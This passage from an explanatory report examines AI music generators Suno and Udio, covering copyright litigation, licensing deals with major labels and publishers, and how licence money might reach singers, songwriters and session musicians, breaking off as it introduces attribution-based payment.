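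British law is stricter about training but may be harder to enforce. The UK has no general exception for commercial training. Lewis Silkin (2024) explained that its "fair dealing" exceptions cover uses such as non-commercial research, criticism and news reporting. But in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, the High Court found that the model did not contain copies of the training images, so importing it into the UK was not infringement. Getty's claim over the training itself had failed earlier because the training took place abroad. If music generators work in the same way, a British songwriter would have little remedy in a British court against a firm that trained in the United States. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal on November 10, 2026.

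### What musicians would gain from a win

A ruling against Suno on fair use would give rights holders great bargaining power. Suno would almost certainly have to settle and license the music it uses, because the possible damages exceed the company's value. The deals with Warner and Universal show that the threat of such a ruling has already had an effect. A ruling for Suno would make future licences cheaper, because rights holders would have only the YouTube claim and cases of memorisation to bargain with.

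Settlement money would go to whoever owns the copyright. In July 2026 a court approved Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, which paid roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 titles. At the same rate, Suno would pay about $181 million for the 60,202 recordings in the second suit. The labels might not share this with their signed artists, but if they did so at the average new-contract royalty of 23.3%, a featured artist would receive about $700 per recording. A session guitarist on the same recording would receive nothing unless a contract or union agreement provided for it.

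GEMA's damages would also leave out performers, because the case concerned compositions. Payment for "Daddy Cool" would go to its writer and publisher, not to the musicians on Boney M.'s record. In the United States, the musicians' union AFM is suing Universal and Warner over their licences to AI firms. It has pointed out that the labels justified their 2024 lawsuits partly by warning about the royalty pools "paid out to artists".

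## What the AI firms earn, and what they pay for licences

Suno and Udio have bought licences from some rights holders, partly because they risk losing in court. None of the parties has published a price, but Suno has disclosed enough about its income to show roughly how much money there is to share.

### Suno's revenue and valuation

In February 2026 Suno had more than 2 million paying subscribers and more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Annual recurring revenue is usually one month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the income actually received over the past year. Suno's figure was $50 million at the start of 2025 and $140 million at the end of September, according to the Statesman. If it rose steadily between these three dates, Suno's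 income for the whole of 2025 was about $120 million.

Suno's annual revenue of $300 million from 2 million subscribers works out to $150 each, or $12.50 a month. Suno charges $8 to $10 a month for its Pro plan and $24 to $30 for Premier, so most subscribers must have the cheaper plan. More than 100 million people have used Suno, and about one in fifty of them pays. Suno does not publish its profit, and its revenue has to cover computing, staff, lawyers and licences. Udio publishes neither its revenue nor its subscriber numbers.

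Record companies earned $31.7 billion worldwide in 2025, about a hundred times Suno's recurring revenue. The gap would be larger on a like-for-like basis, because Suno's figure includes everything its customers pay, while the record companies' figure excludes the share kept by services such as Spotify. Record companies' revenue grew by about $1.9 billion in 2025, six times Suno's recurring revenue.

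Suno's valuation is much larger than its revenue. It raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion in November 2025 (Reuters, *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation*, 2026) and more than $400 million at $5.4 billion in June 2026. *The Next Chapter for Suno* (Shulman, 2026) describes the later valuation as "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash. The investors therefore paid about $400 million for roughly 7.4% of the company, and the $5.4 billion valuation applies that price to the whole company.

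Suno's $5.4 billion valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn in future, allowing for the risk that it loses in court. For example, investors who thought Suno was equally likely to end up worth $10.8 billion or nothing would value it at $5.4 billion today. Nobody paid that sum, and none of it came from musicians, so it would be a mistake to add it to musicians' losses or use it to measure them.

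Growth in subscriptions explains only part of the rise in Suno's valuation. Wieduwilt, who writes the trade blog AI Musicpreneur, put Suno's revenue at roughly $200 million at the time of the November round, so investors valued the firm at about 12 times revenue then and 18 times in June. Suno also settled with Warner in November, which reduced its legal risk and may be one reason investors later paid more relative to revenue. If so, a label's licence can raise an AI firm's value by an amount that has little to do with the licence fee.

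Investors also disagree with critics about what Suno's customers are buying. Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, reports that Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, one of Suno's backers, sees the business as a new habit of people making music for themselves. Shulman's examples are birthday songs, group-chat jokes and songs that hospice patients leave for their families. Few of those customers would otherwise have hired a musician, so if they are typical, most of Suno's revenue has not been diverted from musicians. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, questions whether such uses can sustain a business of that value. A breakdown of revenue by type of customer would help to settle both questions, but Suno has not published one.

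### Who owns a generated song

A generated song can earn money outside Suno, from streaming royalties or an advertiser. Who receives the money depends mostly on Suno's contract with the customer, because copyright often does not apply. In the United States a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. Suno's *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?* warns customers that music made entirely with AI does not qualify, and that writing a prompt does not count as creating the song. Customers who write their own lyrics own those lyrics.

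Suppose a café owner writes the words of a jingle and Suno supplies the tune, the singing and the instruments. A rival café could not use her words, but it could probably play the same tune in its own advertisements without paying her. A car maker that wants music nobody else can use therefore has a reason to hire a composer. A video maker who needs two minutes of background guitar has much less reason to hire one, since hardly anyone would copy the music.

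Suno tells Pro and Premier subscribers on one help page that they "generally are not considered the owner" of their songs, and on another that they are. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reports that the company revised its wording weeks after the Warner deal. Under the terms in force since September 3, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, Suno assigns to paying subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output it owns. If a fully generated song has no copyright, Suno may have very little to assign. In practice, subscribers get permission to sell the song and Suno's agreement not to claim the proceeds.

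Since September 3, Suno subscribers have had to use a download on a song before they can release, sell or license it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Pro subscribers get 20 downloads a month and Premier subscribers get 60, and both can buy more. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only. Remixes of another user's song remain non-commercial on every plan.

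The download limits make mass uploading much more expensive. On the $8 Pro plan, the cap of 20 downloads raises the cost of each exported song from 1.6 cents to 40 cents. Each exported song also costs 40 cents on the $24 Premier plan. In an example from University of Chicago researchers, an uploader released 6,000 tracks for about $126. That uploader would now pay Suno around $2,400, and would need about twelve tracks with 6,000 plays a month to break even, instead of one.

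The download limits will do less to reduce the total number of generated songs on streaming services. Two million subscribers with at least 20 downloads each can still export 40 million songs a month, while DistroKid delivered about 2 million tracks a month to one major streaming service earlier in 2026. Suno also left professionals a way around the limits. Its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) confirms that Premier subscribers can export without limit from Suno Studio, its editing software. A determined uploader could probably do the same, though each song would take more work.

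After its deal with Universal, Udio told customers in *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership* that it had disabled downloads of audio, video and stems (the separate vocal and instrumental parts of a song). In return, it raised monthly credits from 1,200 to 2,400 on the Standard plan and from 4,800 to 6,000 on the Pro plan, and gave every subscriber 1,000 extra.

Udio's customers can make more songs, but they cannot upload them to Spotify or sell them to an advertiser. The songs therefore add nothing to the streams that share the royalty pool, and they take few commissions from composers. Udio could still cost musicians money if people listened to it instead of paying for a streaming service. Udio and the rights holders it pays keep all the income from the service, whereas Suno's customers can keep the royalties their songs earn elsewhere.

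### The deals with Universal and Warner

Universal's agreement with Udio, announced on October 29, 2025, combined a payment to settle its lawsuit with licences for recordings and compositions. Udio was to build a new subscription service, trained on licensed music, in which fans could remix and share songs within the platform. Universal said its artists would choose whether to take part. It did not disclose the payment, the royalty rate or the method for dividing the money among recordings.

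Warner signed a similar deal with Udio three weeks later. Neither deal had produced much for artists by September 2026, when Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, described Udio's new platform as still to come. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) quotes his note to staff, which also lists Spotify, Klay and Stability among Warner's AI partners.

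Warner's deal with Suno, announced on November 25, 2025, is looser because customers can still download their songs, though Suno agreed to limit downloads and to replace its models with licensed ones. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner for an undisclosed price. The sale makes the deal harder to value because Warner received money both for a business its artists had no share in and for music in which many of them did. If Suno had paid more for Songkick and less for the licence, its total cost would have been the same but the artists would have received less. There is no published evidence that Suno overpaid for Songkick.

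TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* reports that Kyncl said at the time that Warner's principles included an opt-in for the use of artists' "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs". That list does not include the use of recordings to train a model, so an artist might be able to stop Suno from imitating her voice but not from training on her records. Engadget's *Warner Music drops lawsuit against AI music platform Suno* treated participation as voluntary in general, but noted that Warner had not explained how it would work.

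Suno released version 6 of its models, the first product of the partnership, on September 9, 2026. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that the company had trained it from scratch on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno says the user data records which of two generated versions a customer preferred, and does not include audio that customers upload. Universal and Sony dispute this account of the training in their second lawsuit.

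Constantin (2026) noted in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno had not said which catalogues it used, or how much of them. Suno could have used a little or a great deal, since Warner Music Group says its publishing arm's catalogue alone contains more than a million copyrights.

Warner says its artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. The services that individual artists can choose to join, such as letting fans remix their songs, are still in early trials. Brody calls them "phase two". Suno's terms have also changed since the settlement. Warner's announcement said that free users would not be able to download songs, but Suno gave them seven downloads. Warner may well have agreed to the change, but outsiders have not seen the contract.

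### BMG, Believe and the independents

BMG, which had never sued Suno, licensed its music to the company in August 2026. The agreement covers BMG's recordings and compositions, and artists and songwriters who choose to participate will be paid, according to *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026), published by BMG's parent company, Bertelsmann. It also settles Suno's past use of BMG's music, apparently for the whole catalogue. Songwriters can refuse to join the new products, but BMG may already have settled any claims they had over the old models. Neither company has said how much Suno paid for that past use, or whether those who opt out will receive a share.

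Believe, a French music company, and TuneCore, its distributor for self-releasing artists, refused in April to distribute songs made with Suno but reversed this in September. Shulman (2026) wrote in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* that their artists could choose to take part in new products and that both companies could deliver songs made with the new models to streaming services. Axios reported that Suno was adding music by participating artists to the models.

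Suno also promised to watermark its songs, which should help distributors catch fraud. Spotify charges a distributor €10 a month for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal*, and TuneCore passes the charge on to the customer.

Merlin negotiates licences for independent labels and distributors. In August 2025 the voice-generation company ElevenLabs launched a music generator with licences from Merlin for recordings and from Kobalt for compositions. Kobalt said that its songwriters had to opt in and would share in revenue. ElevenLabs advertised the generated music for commercial use in films, podcasts, advertisements and games, where it competes with musicians for commissioned work. In January 2026 Merlin also signed with Udio, whose service is closed and so can barely compete for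 that work.

| Licence | Music covered | Can users take songs elsewhere? | Who chooses to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs with Merlin and Kobalt, August 2025 | Recordings (Merlin) and compositions (Kobalt) | Yes, including for commercial use | Merlin's member companies; Kobalt's songwriters |
| Udio with Universal, October 2025 | Recordings and compositions | No | Artists |
| Udio with Warner, November 2025 | Recordings and compositions | No | Artists and songwriters |
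| Suno with Warner, November 2025 | Warner's catalogue, extent undisclosed | Yes, with limits on downloads | Artists and songwriters, for voice, likeness and compositions; unclear for training |
| Udio with Merlin, January 2026 | Recordings | No | Merlin's member companies |
| Suno with BMG, August 2026 | Recordings and compositions | Yes, with limits on downloads | Artists and songwriters |
| Suno with Believe and TuneCore, September 2026 | Music by participating artists | Yes, with limits on downloads | Artists |

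A Merlin member is a company, so its decision to opt in does not by itself show that the musicians on its records agreed.

### GEMA's price

GEMA, unusually, has published the licence terms it wants. In September 2024, four months before it sued Suno, it proposed that generative AI providers pay 30% of their net revenue to songwriters and publishers, with a minimum payment. It also wanted a further share when customers use the generated music elsewhere, such as on a streaming service. The proposal covers only compositions, so providers would still need licences for recordings.

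Thirty percent of Suno's $300 million would be about $90 million a year. GEMA would collect less, because it would charge only for its own repertoire and territory. Songwriters and publishers worldwide would receive the full amount if every collecting society obtained the same terms.

GEMA's 30% rate is about twice what songwriters and publishers get from streaming, where the recording side receives four times as much as they do. If labels insisted on the same ratio for AI, they would want 120% of Suno's revenue on top of GEMA's 30%. Either labels would have to accept a much smaller advantage over songwriters than they have in streaming, or GEMA would have to accept less than 30%. GEMA can reasonably argue that the old ratio should not apply, since a generator that learns melody, harmony and lyrics draws on compositions as much as on recordings. But the labels have already signed contracts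 with Suno and Udio, and may have settled the division in their own favour.

The table shows what different rates would produce at Suno's February revenue.

| Share of revenue paid to all rights holders | Payment per year | Compared with record companies' 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | 0.1% |
| 30% | $90 million | 0.3% |
| 70%, about the share in streaming | $210 million | 0.7% |

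University of Chicago researchers estimate that generated tracks took $13.4 million from Spotify's royalty pool in five months, a rate of about $32 million a year. A licence costing Suno 11% of its revenue would pay music owners the same amount. This is encouraging for musicians, but the comparison leaves out other streaming services and lost commissions. The licence money would also go to the owners of the training recordings, who may not be the people losing streams.

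Licence fees could far less easily make up for the losses that PMP Strategy forecast. To replace €4 billion a year at GEMA's rate, AI firms would need to earn about €13 billion a year from music, more than 40 times what Suno earns. When an advertiser replaces a composer with an AI music subscription, rights holders can share at most the subscription fee, whatever the rate.

### Do the licences return value to music?

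Kyncl presents the Suno deal as a new source of income for artists and songwriters, who would earn from people making music as well as from people listening to it. Some evidence supports this view. Suno used to pay nothing to the companies whose recordings it trained on, and now pays some of them. It has also withdrawn its earlier models and restricted downloads, which it had little commercial reason to do on its own. BMG's deal also shows that a rights holder can be paid for past use without going to court.

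The licences also give labels a reason to want AI music to grow. Suppose Suno's expansion costs a label $10 million in streaming income but earns it $15 million in licence fees, leaving it $5 million ahead. At the average new-contract royalty of 23.3%, its signed artists lose about $2.3 million in streaming royalties, which they recover only if the label shares enough of the licence fees with them.

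Believe, a distributor, can earn money by delivering Suno's songs to streaming services, where they compete for the same royalty pool as the music its artists record themselves. Believe insisted on safeguards first, and TuneCore artists who use Suno gain from the new arrangement. Artists who don't use Suno face more competition, and they are paid only if they agree to take part in Suno's products and those products make money.

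Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the major labels, then negotiating with Suno and Udio, wanted licence fees and a small stake in each firm. Universal, Sony and Warner had previously taken stakes in Spotify, and Sony and Warner made hundreds of millions of dollars by selling shares when Spotify went public in 2018. The announcements of the deals with Suno and Udio do not mention equity, so the labels may not have received any.

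A stake in an AI firm could be worth more to a label than royalties. A 2% stake in Suno would have been worth $49 million at the November 2025 valuation and about $100 million by June 2026, after dilution by new investors. A label with such a stake could accept a low licence fee and still do well, but its artists would receive nothing from the shares unless the label chose to distribute the gain.

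The labels' interests differ, however. Universal allows Udio to operate only as a closed service and continues to sue Suno. Warner accepts downloads from Suno, but it joined Sony in suing Anthropic in August 2026. Warner probably wants to charge for its catalogue wherever it can and sue where it cannot, since a label that had simply come to depend on AI firms would be unlikely to start such a case.

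Brody has said that the purpose of the partnerships is to build new products, not to acquire training data. If Suno is paying for cooperation, the fee may not depend on which recordings it used or how often. The labels would then have no obvious rule for dividing the fee, whereas a royalty on each use of a song would be tied to that song.

MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that Warner and BMG have not disclosed how much individual creators will receive or how they will distribute the money. The total payments are also confidential. The public statements are consistent with Suno paying Warner a few million dollars a year or a large part of its revenue. Nobody outside the companies can therefore work out what a recording is worth as training data, whether the settlements covered the fees that rights holders missed, or whether independents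 got worse terms than the majors.

It is also impossible to say whether licences return more to music than generators take from it. Even the total value of Warner's agreement with Suno would not show the price of the future licence, because the deal also covered past claims and the sale of Songkick. Some of the figures may come out in court. Sony cites Udio's licences as proof that a market for training data exists, which gives Udio's lawyers good reason to ask what buyers in that market paid.

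## Whether licence money reaches performers and songwriters

A label that licenses its catalogue to an AI firm has to decide how much of the fee to pass on to its musicians, and its existing contracts with them only partly determine the amount.

### Dividing a $1,000,000 licence fee

Suppose an AI firm pays a music company $1,000,000 to train on 1,000 songs. The company controls both copyrights in every song and divides the fee equally, so each song earns $1,000. A singer signed to the company's label performed one of the songs, a songwriter wrote it alone for the company's publisher, and the label hired a guitarist and three other players for the session.

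No company has published its rates for AI income, so this example uses typical streaming rates. The recording gets 80% of the money and the composition gets 20%. The singer gets 23.3% of the recording money, the average royalty in new major-label contracts in Britain in 2021, and the songwriter gets 68% of the composition money. The guitarist gets nothing beyond the original session fee.

The recording then earns $800, and the singer is due $186.40 of that. The composition earns $200, and the songwriter receives $136 of that. The company keeps the remaining $677.60.

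The singer gets her $186.40 in cash only if her royalties have already repaid her advance. If she still owes $20,000, the label keeps the money and reduces her balance to about $19,814. She then benefits only if her records later earn enough to clear the rest.

Different assumptions change the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Singer | Songwriter | Guitarist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming rates, advance repaid | $186 | $136 | $0 |
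| Streaming rates, advance not repaid | $0 in cash | $136 | $0 |
| Old contract with a 12.5% royalty | $100 | $136 | $0 |
| Fee split equally between recording and composition | $117 | $340 | $0 |
| Recording money divided as US law requires for webcasters | $360 | $136 | $5 |

In the last row, the singer receives 45% of the recording money and the four players share 2.5%. The guitarist would receive very little even under this rule, which guarantees session musicians a share.

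The singer and the songwriter disagree about how to split AI licence money between the recording and the composition. A company that owns both a label and a publisher has a reason to assign the money to recordings, because labels pass on less of their income than publishers do. It keeps about $678 per song under the streaming split but only about $544 under an equal one.

The company also has to decide how much of the payment to divide among the songs. Real deals have combined licences with compensation for past copying. If the company kept half of the $1,000,000 as its own compensation and divided only the rest, every payment in the table would halve.

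### What the labels have said about sharing

The major labels have said that their musicians will benefit. Universal presented its settlement with Udio as proof of its "commitment to do what's right by our artists and songwriters". Warner called its deal with Suno "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone" and has promised its artists and songwriters a share of Suno's subscription revenue. A Universal spokesperson later said that the company makes AI licensing agreements to ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated.

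None of these statements gives a percentage, mentions session musicians, or makes clear whether the labels will share the settlement money for past training as well as the income from new licences. In June, the music business news site Complete Music Update (2026) said it was unclear how artists and songwriters would be paid for training. The following month, its article *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026) described a general expectation that the majors would set artists' AI royalties on their own and pay session musicians nothing.

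Reports also differ on consent. According to Complete Music Update, the majors have said they will ask artists and writers before allowing voice clones and mash-ups, but seem to plan to include everyone in general AI training by default. Planet Money reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of training. Both could be true if Universal includes artists' recordings until they object, but then the training data would include recordings by artists who never heard about the choice and never agreed.

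### The musicians' union against Universal and Warner

Session musicians cannot rely on copyright for a share of licence money. In a letter to the court, Warner Music Group (2026) noted that members of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) own no copyright in the recordings they play on, so any right to payment has to come from a contract. The union believes it has such a contract in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), which sets pay and conditions for instrumentalists on major-label recordings in the United States and Canada.

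The AFM sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026, in a federal court in Manhattan. It alleges that they licensed members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the musicians. (Universal has licensed only Udio.) The union relies on Article 21(a) of the SRLA, which covers any "new use" of a recording, meaning a use for a purpose outside the agreement. For a new use, the company must pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. If a label licenses a record for a television advertisement, for example, the players get what the union's agreement on commercials would pay them for a session.

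The clause applies to recordings made under union agreements as far back as January 1954, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026). The label must also tell the union which recordings it has licensed, who the artists are, who received the licence and what the recordings will be used for. The union says it has received none of this information about Suno or Udio, and it estimates that the deals cover thousands of SRLA recordings.

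Universal and Warner reply that Article 21(a) sets no price itself but takes one from another union agreement, and that no AFM agreement covers AI training. Universal's lawyers wrote that musicians cannot claim a payment "measured by an agreement that does not exist". Warner adds that the parties signed the current SRLA in March 2023, before Suno and Udio launched, and that no union agreement entitles members to settlement money. Both labels say the musicians should seek AI payments in the negotiations for the next SRLA.

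The labels have the stronger argument about price. At a hearing on July 21, the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that there is no rate for AI use and no underlying agreement on it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. It is also hard to see how the usual fee per player would work for training. If a new agreement set the fee at $200, the four players on each song in the earlier example would cost the label $800, all that the recording earned. For some other uses, such as video games, the SRLA instead gives musicians a percentage of the label's licensing income, which would be easier to apply to AI.

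Judge Edgardo Ramos seemed to have some sympathy for both sides. He asked Universal, "why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?" He also compared AI to sampling in rap, a dispute that unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why this one was different. Universal's lawyer agreed with the judge that the company does not say musicians "are not entitled to anything", only that the two sides have to negotiate the amount. That concession is useful to the union in future talks, but it does not oblige the labels to share money they have already received.

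In its reply to the labels' motions (described in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*), the union made two arguments that do not depend on an AI rate.

The first dispute is over when labels must notify the union. The labels say they have to do so only for uses for which some agreement sets a payment. The union answers that the duty applies whether or not a payment is set, since otherwise a label could avoid it by never filing a notice. If the union wins this point, the notices would show which recordings the labels had licensed. No one would be paid directly as a result, but musicians need that information to claim a share under any system that pays by recording.

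The SRLA already sets rates for sampling, which covers encoding part of a recording into a computer to play back in another song. These rates fit ordinary song generation poorly, because a trained model does not play back stored clips. They may fit Udio's planned service, reportedly called Starstruck, better. It is to have modes named Cover, Reimagine, Remix and Create, each built around particular artists and recordings. If Remix puts part of a real recording into a user's song, the players on that recording would have a more conventional claim.

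The court has not yet decided any of this. Ramos paused discovery, in which the labels would have to hand over documents, and encouraged the parties to keep bargaining. Houghton (2026) reported in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* on September 15 that Ramos was still considering the motions to dismiss, and no ruling had appeared by early December. If he grants the motions, musicians will have to win AI payments entirely through bargaining, but if he denies them, discovery could reveal the licence terms.

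On July 27 the union also filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers, accusing the labels of refusing to provide information. The charge also names Sony, which is not part of the lawsuit. The NLRB's *Warner Records, Inc., Atlantic Recording Corp., Sony Music Entertainment, UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026) lists the case as open. In October the union launched a campaign for consent, credit and compensation, and the American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026) gave November 3 as the date talks on the new SRLA would resume.

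Session singers have negotiated some rules on AI through a different union, SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and vocalists. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label that releases a track with a wholly synthetic voice must pay a distribution fund the streaming royalties it would have owed for a human singer. This protects singers when a label replaces them on its own records, but it does not pay them for AI training. The agreement does show that a union and the labels can agree a price for AI use once both sides want to.

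### Songwriters and independent artists

Songwriters have a royalty rate but often cannot tell whether the company has applied it. Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter who founded the advocacy group the 100 Percenters, wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal. She told Planet Money that good songwriters are not afraid of AI taking their jobs. She wants to know what percentage of a settlement she would receive if it covered "Replay".

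To answer Red, Universal would have to say whether "Replay" was in the deal, how much of the money it assigned to the song, and how much of that amount belongs to the composition. If "Replay" were one of the 1,000 songs in the example and Red owned a quarter of the writers' share, she would receive $34, but she could not check that figure without Universal's answers.

More of these payments now depend on publishers. Udio made deals with the publisher Kobalt in April 2026 and the US National Music Publishers' Association in June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Songwriters whose publishers take part at least have a contract under which they can ask for a share.

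An independent artist who owns both copyrights in a song would keep the whole $1,000 in the example, apart from any distributor's fee, while the signed singer gets less than a fifth of that. But an AI firm has little reason to negotiate with one person over a few songs, so the independent artist may never receive an offer. Merlin and TuneCore give some independents a way into these deals, but a musician outside them has nobody to negotiate for her.

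An independent musician's main hope of payment for past training is a copyright class action. In June 2026 Hagens Berman, a law firm known for its part in the $260 billion US tobacco settlement, joined a case for independent artists against Suno and Udio. A large firm can pay for years of litigation that no single independent artist could afford. But any money won would be shared among many recordings, as the plaintiffs allege that the two companies copied tens of millions. A $1 billion settlement divided among 20 million recordings would come to $50 each before legal fees.

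### Claims over names and voices

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. A label can own a singer's recordings without owning this right. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on the artists' advocacy blog The Trichordist, argues that this holds even when the singer made the recording as work for hire, meaning the label owns the copyright from the start. A musician can still give up the right in a separate clause, so whether she keeps it depends on what she signed.

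The singer-songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery filed a proposed class action against Suno on this basis in Massachusetts in August 2026. They accuse the company of extracting and exploiting the features that identify a musician, and compare it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb other people's identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The suit relies on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico and on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

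The Illinois law requires a company to get written consent before it collects biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, far more than any payment in the licence example. But a voiceprint usually means a measurement that can identify a speaker, and the plaintiffs must show that Suno made one. A system that learns to produce a similar voice may not have collected anything the law covers.

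Sixteen more plaintiffs joined the class action against Suno on November 24, bringing the total to 20 (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). They include The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Suno had argued that the four original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, and the new group adds living plaintiffs in ten more states.

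The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss, but probably not on the merits. An amended complaint replaces the original, which usually makes a motion against the original pointless, and judges often deny it for that reason alone. Houghton reports that Kelley acted "in light of the new filing", which suggests that this was her reason. Suno can move to dismiss the new complaint, and Houghton's conclusion that prompts with artists' names are becoming a major legal liability is premature.

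The amended complaint also covers version 6 of Suno's models, which the company says it built from scratch on licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a label's licence for recordings gives Suno no rights over a musician's identity. They say version 6 still accepts their names as prompts. According to them, entering the name of Franz Nicolay, an accordionist and one of the new plaintiffs, produced accordion-led folk-punk, and entering Willie Colón's name produced salsa with trombones and lyrics containing his name.

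Suno says the claims have no merit. A spokesperson said its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics and do not allow direct imitation. In the labels' first case, Suno had said it blocked prompts naming artists.

Suno's explanation is consistent with most of the results the plaintiffs describe. If its software replaced "Willie Colón" with "New York salsa, prominent trombone", the model would produce trombone salsa without having kept anything specific to Colón. It is harder to explain why his name appears in the lyrics, since a general description would not include it, but another part of the system might have written the lyrics from the original prompt.

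Much therefore depends on whether letting customers type in Colón's name as a shortcut to a style is a commercial use of his name. If it is, Suno could be liable even if no output sounds like him. The company could reduce that risk by rejecting such prompts, but customers could still describe the style without naming him, for example by asking for salsa with trombones.

These claims are worth most to musicians the public can recognise. Customers type in the names of famous singers, not those of the guitarists who played on their records. The Illinois law could help a little-known backing singer, because it protects voiceprints regardless of fame, but a guitarist has no voiceprint on an instrumental recording. The Trichordist lists instrumental technique among the characteristics AI could imitate, but a session player would have to show that listeners connect a particular technique with her.

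### Suno's Spark grants

Suno also pays some independent musicians directly through its Spark programme, which offers unsigned artists mentoring, marketing budgets and cash grants from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Houghton (2026) examined the programme's agreement in *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* and objected to three of its terms.

- Recipients may never portray Suno or its products in a negative light.
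- Suno may use their name, image and likeness in its promotions for ever.
- They may not work with or promote rival AI music companies, such as Udio or ElevenLabs, until 60 days after the programme ends.

The 60-day restriction is short, and companies often ask for similar terms when they sponsor artists. The other two terms last much longer. A musician who took $10,000 in 2026 could still be unable to complain in 2036 if Suno began imitating her voice. Depending on its wording, the first term could also discourage her from joining a lawsuit against the company. She would also give up some control over her name and likeness, the kind of right that Isbell and the other plaintiffs are trying to enforce.

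For an individual musician, a grant can be worth more than a licence. The singer in the earlier example would need more than a hundred songs in the catalogue to earn $20,000 at $186 each. But Suno chooses who receives a grant, and the payment doesn't depend on whose recordings it used. Spark is closer to marketing or sponsorship than to compensation for training, and the recipients might not be musicians who lost income.

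### What an opt-in is worth

In a June 2026 open letter, creator groups called for the right to refuse AI uses, advance information about each deal, and a clear statement of the percentages going to the creator, the label or publisher, and the AI firm. The European Music Managers Alliance summarised the first demand as "No more opt-ins", apparently meaning that companies should stop opting people in automatically. According to Complete Music Update (2026), the majors sometimes tell artists that these questions can wait while new business models develop. Creator groups reply that it is easier to secure commitments before the money arrives. That seems right, since artists have less bargaining power once they have agreed.

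The labels have a practical reason for resisting individual consent. Six people contributed to each song in the earlier example. If each would agree 90% of the time, and any of them could refuse, the company could license only about 530 of its 1,000 songs, and would have to contact thousands of people to find out which. A union could solve much of this by agreeing terms for all the session players at once, but a player who objected would have to accept the majority's decision.

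Asking only the featured artist is simpler, but then she decides for everyone else on the recording. She may also have little choice herself. If she permanently signed the recording over to the label, she cannot license it elsewhere on better terms. A self-releasing artist has more freedom because she can change distributors, but her distributor can still change its policy without asking her, as Believe and TuneCore did when they began distributing songs from Suno after calling it a "pirate studio".

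An artist may also agree to terms that leave her worse off. Suppose competition from generated music costs the singer $300, and the licence would pay her $186. Refusing would hardly affect the generator, which can learn her style from thousands of other recordings, so she would lose the $300 anyway. Accepting reduces her loss to $114. Every singer in the catalogue faces the same choice, so all of them may accept, although each would prefer that nobody did. A high opt-in rate would therefore not show that the artists thought the price was fair. They might do better by refusing together, but only if the AI firm needs their permission, and American courts have not yet decided whether it does.

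## Paying musicians by traced influence

Outsiders do not know how the companies that have licensed music to Suno and Udio will divide the money among recordings. Under one proposal, whenever a customer generated a song, the AI firm would estimate how much each training recording had contributed to it, a process called attribution, and credit those recordings with part of the customer's payment. A folk singer whose records had shaped thousands of generated songs would earn more than one whose records had shaped ten, and her income would grow along with the AI firm's.

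In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call their version Generative Content ID, after the YouTube system that finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and sends the owner a share of the revenue. YouTube's task is easier because the music is in the video. A generated song usually contains no passage from any training recording, so the AI firm has to work out what the model learned from each one.

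### Removing a song to see what changes

Deng and colleagues define influence by comparing two models. A developer trains one on the whole collection and the other on everything except one song, A, and then checks how probable each model finds a generated track, T:

influence of A on T = log P(T | model trained with A) − log P(T | model trained without A)

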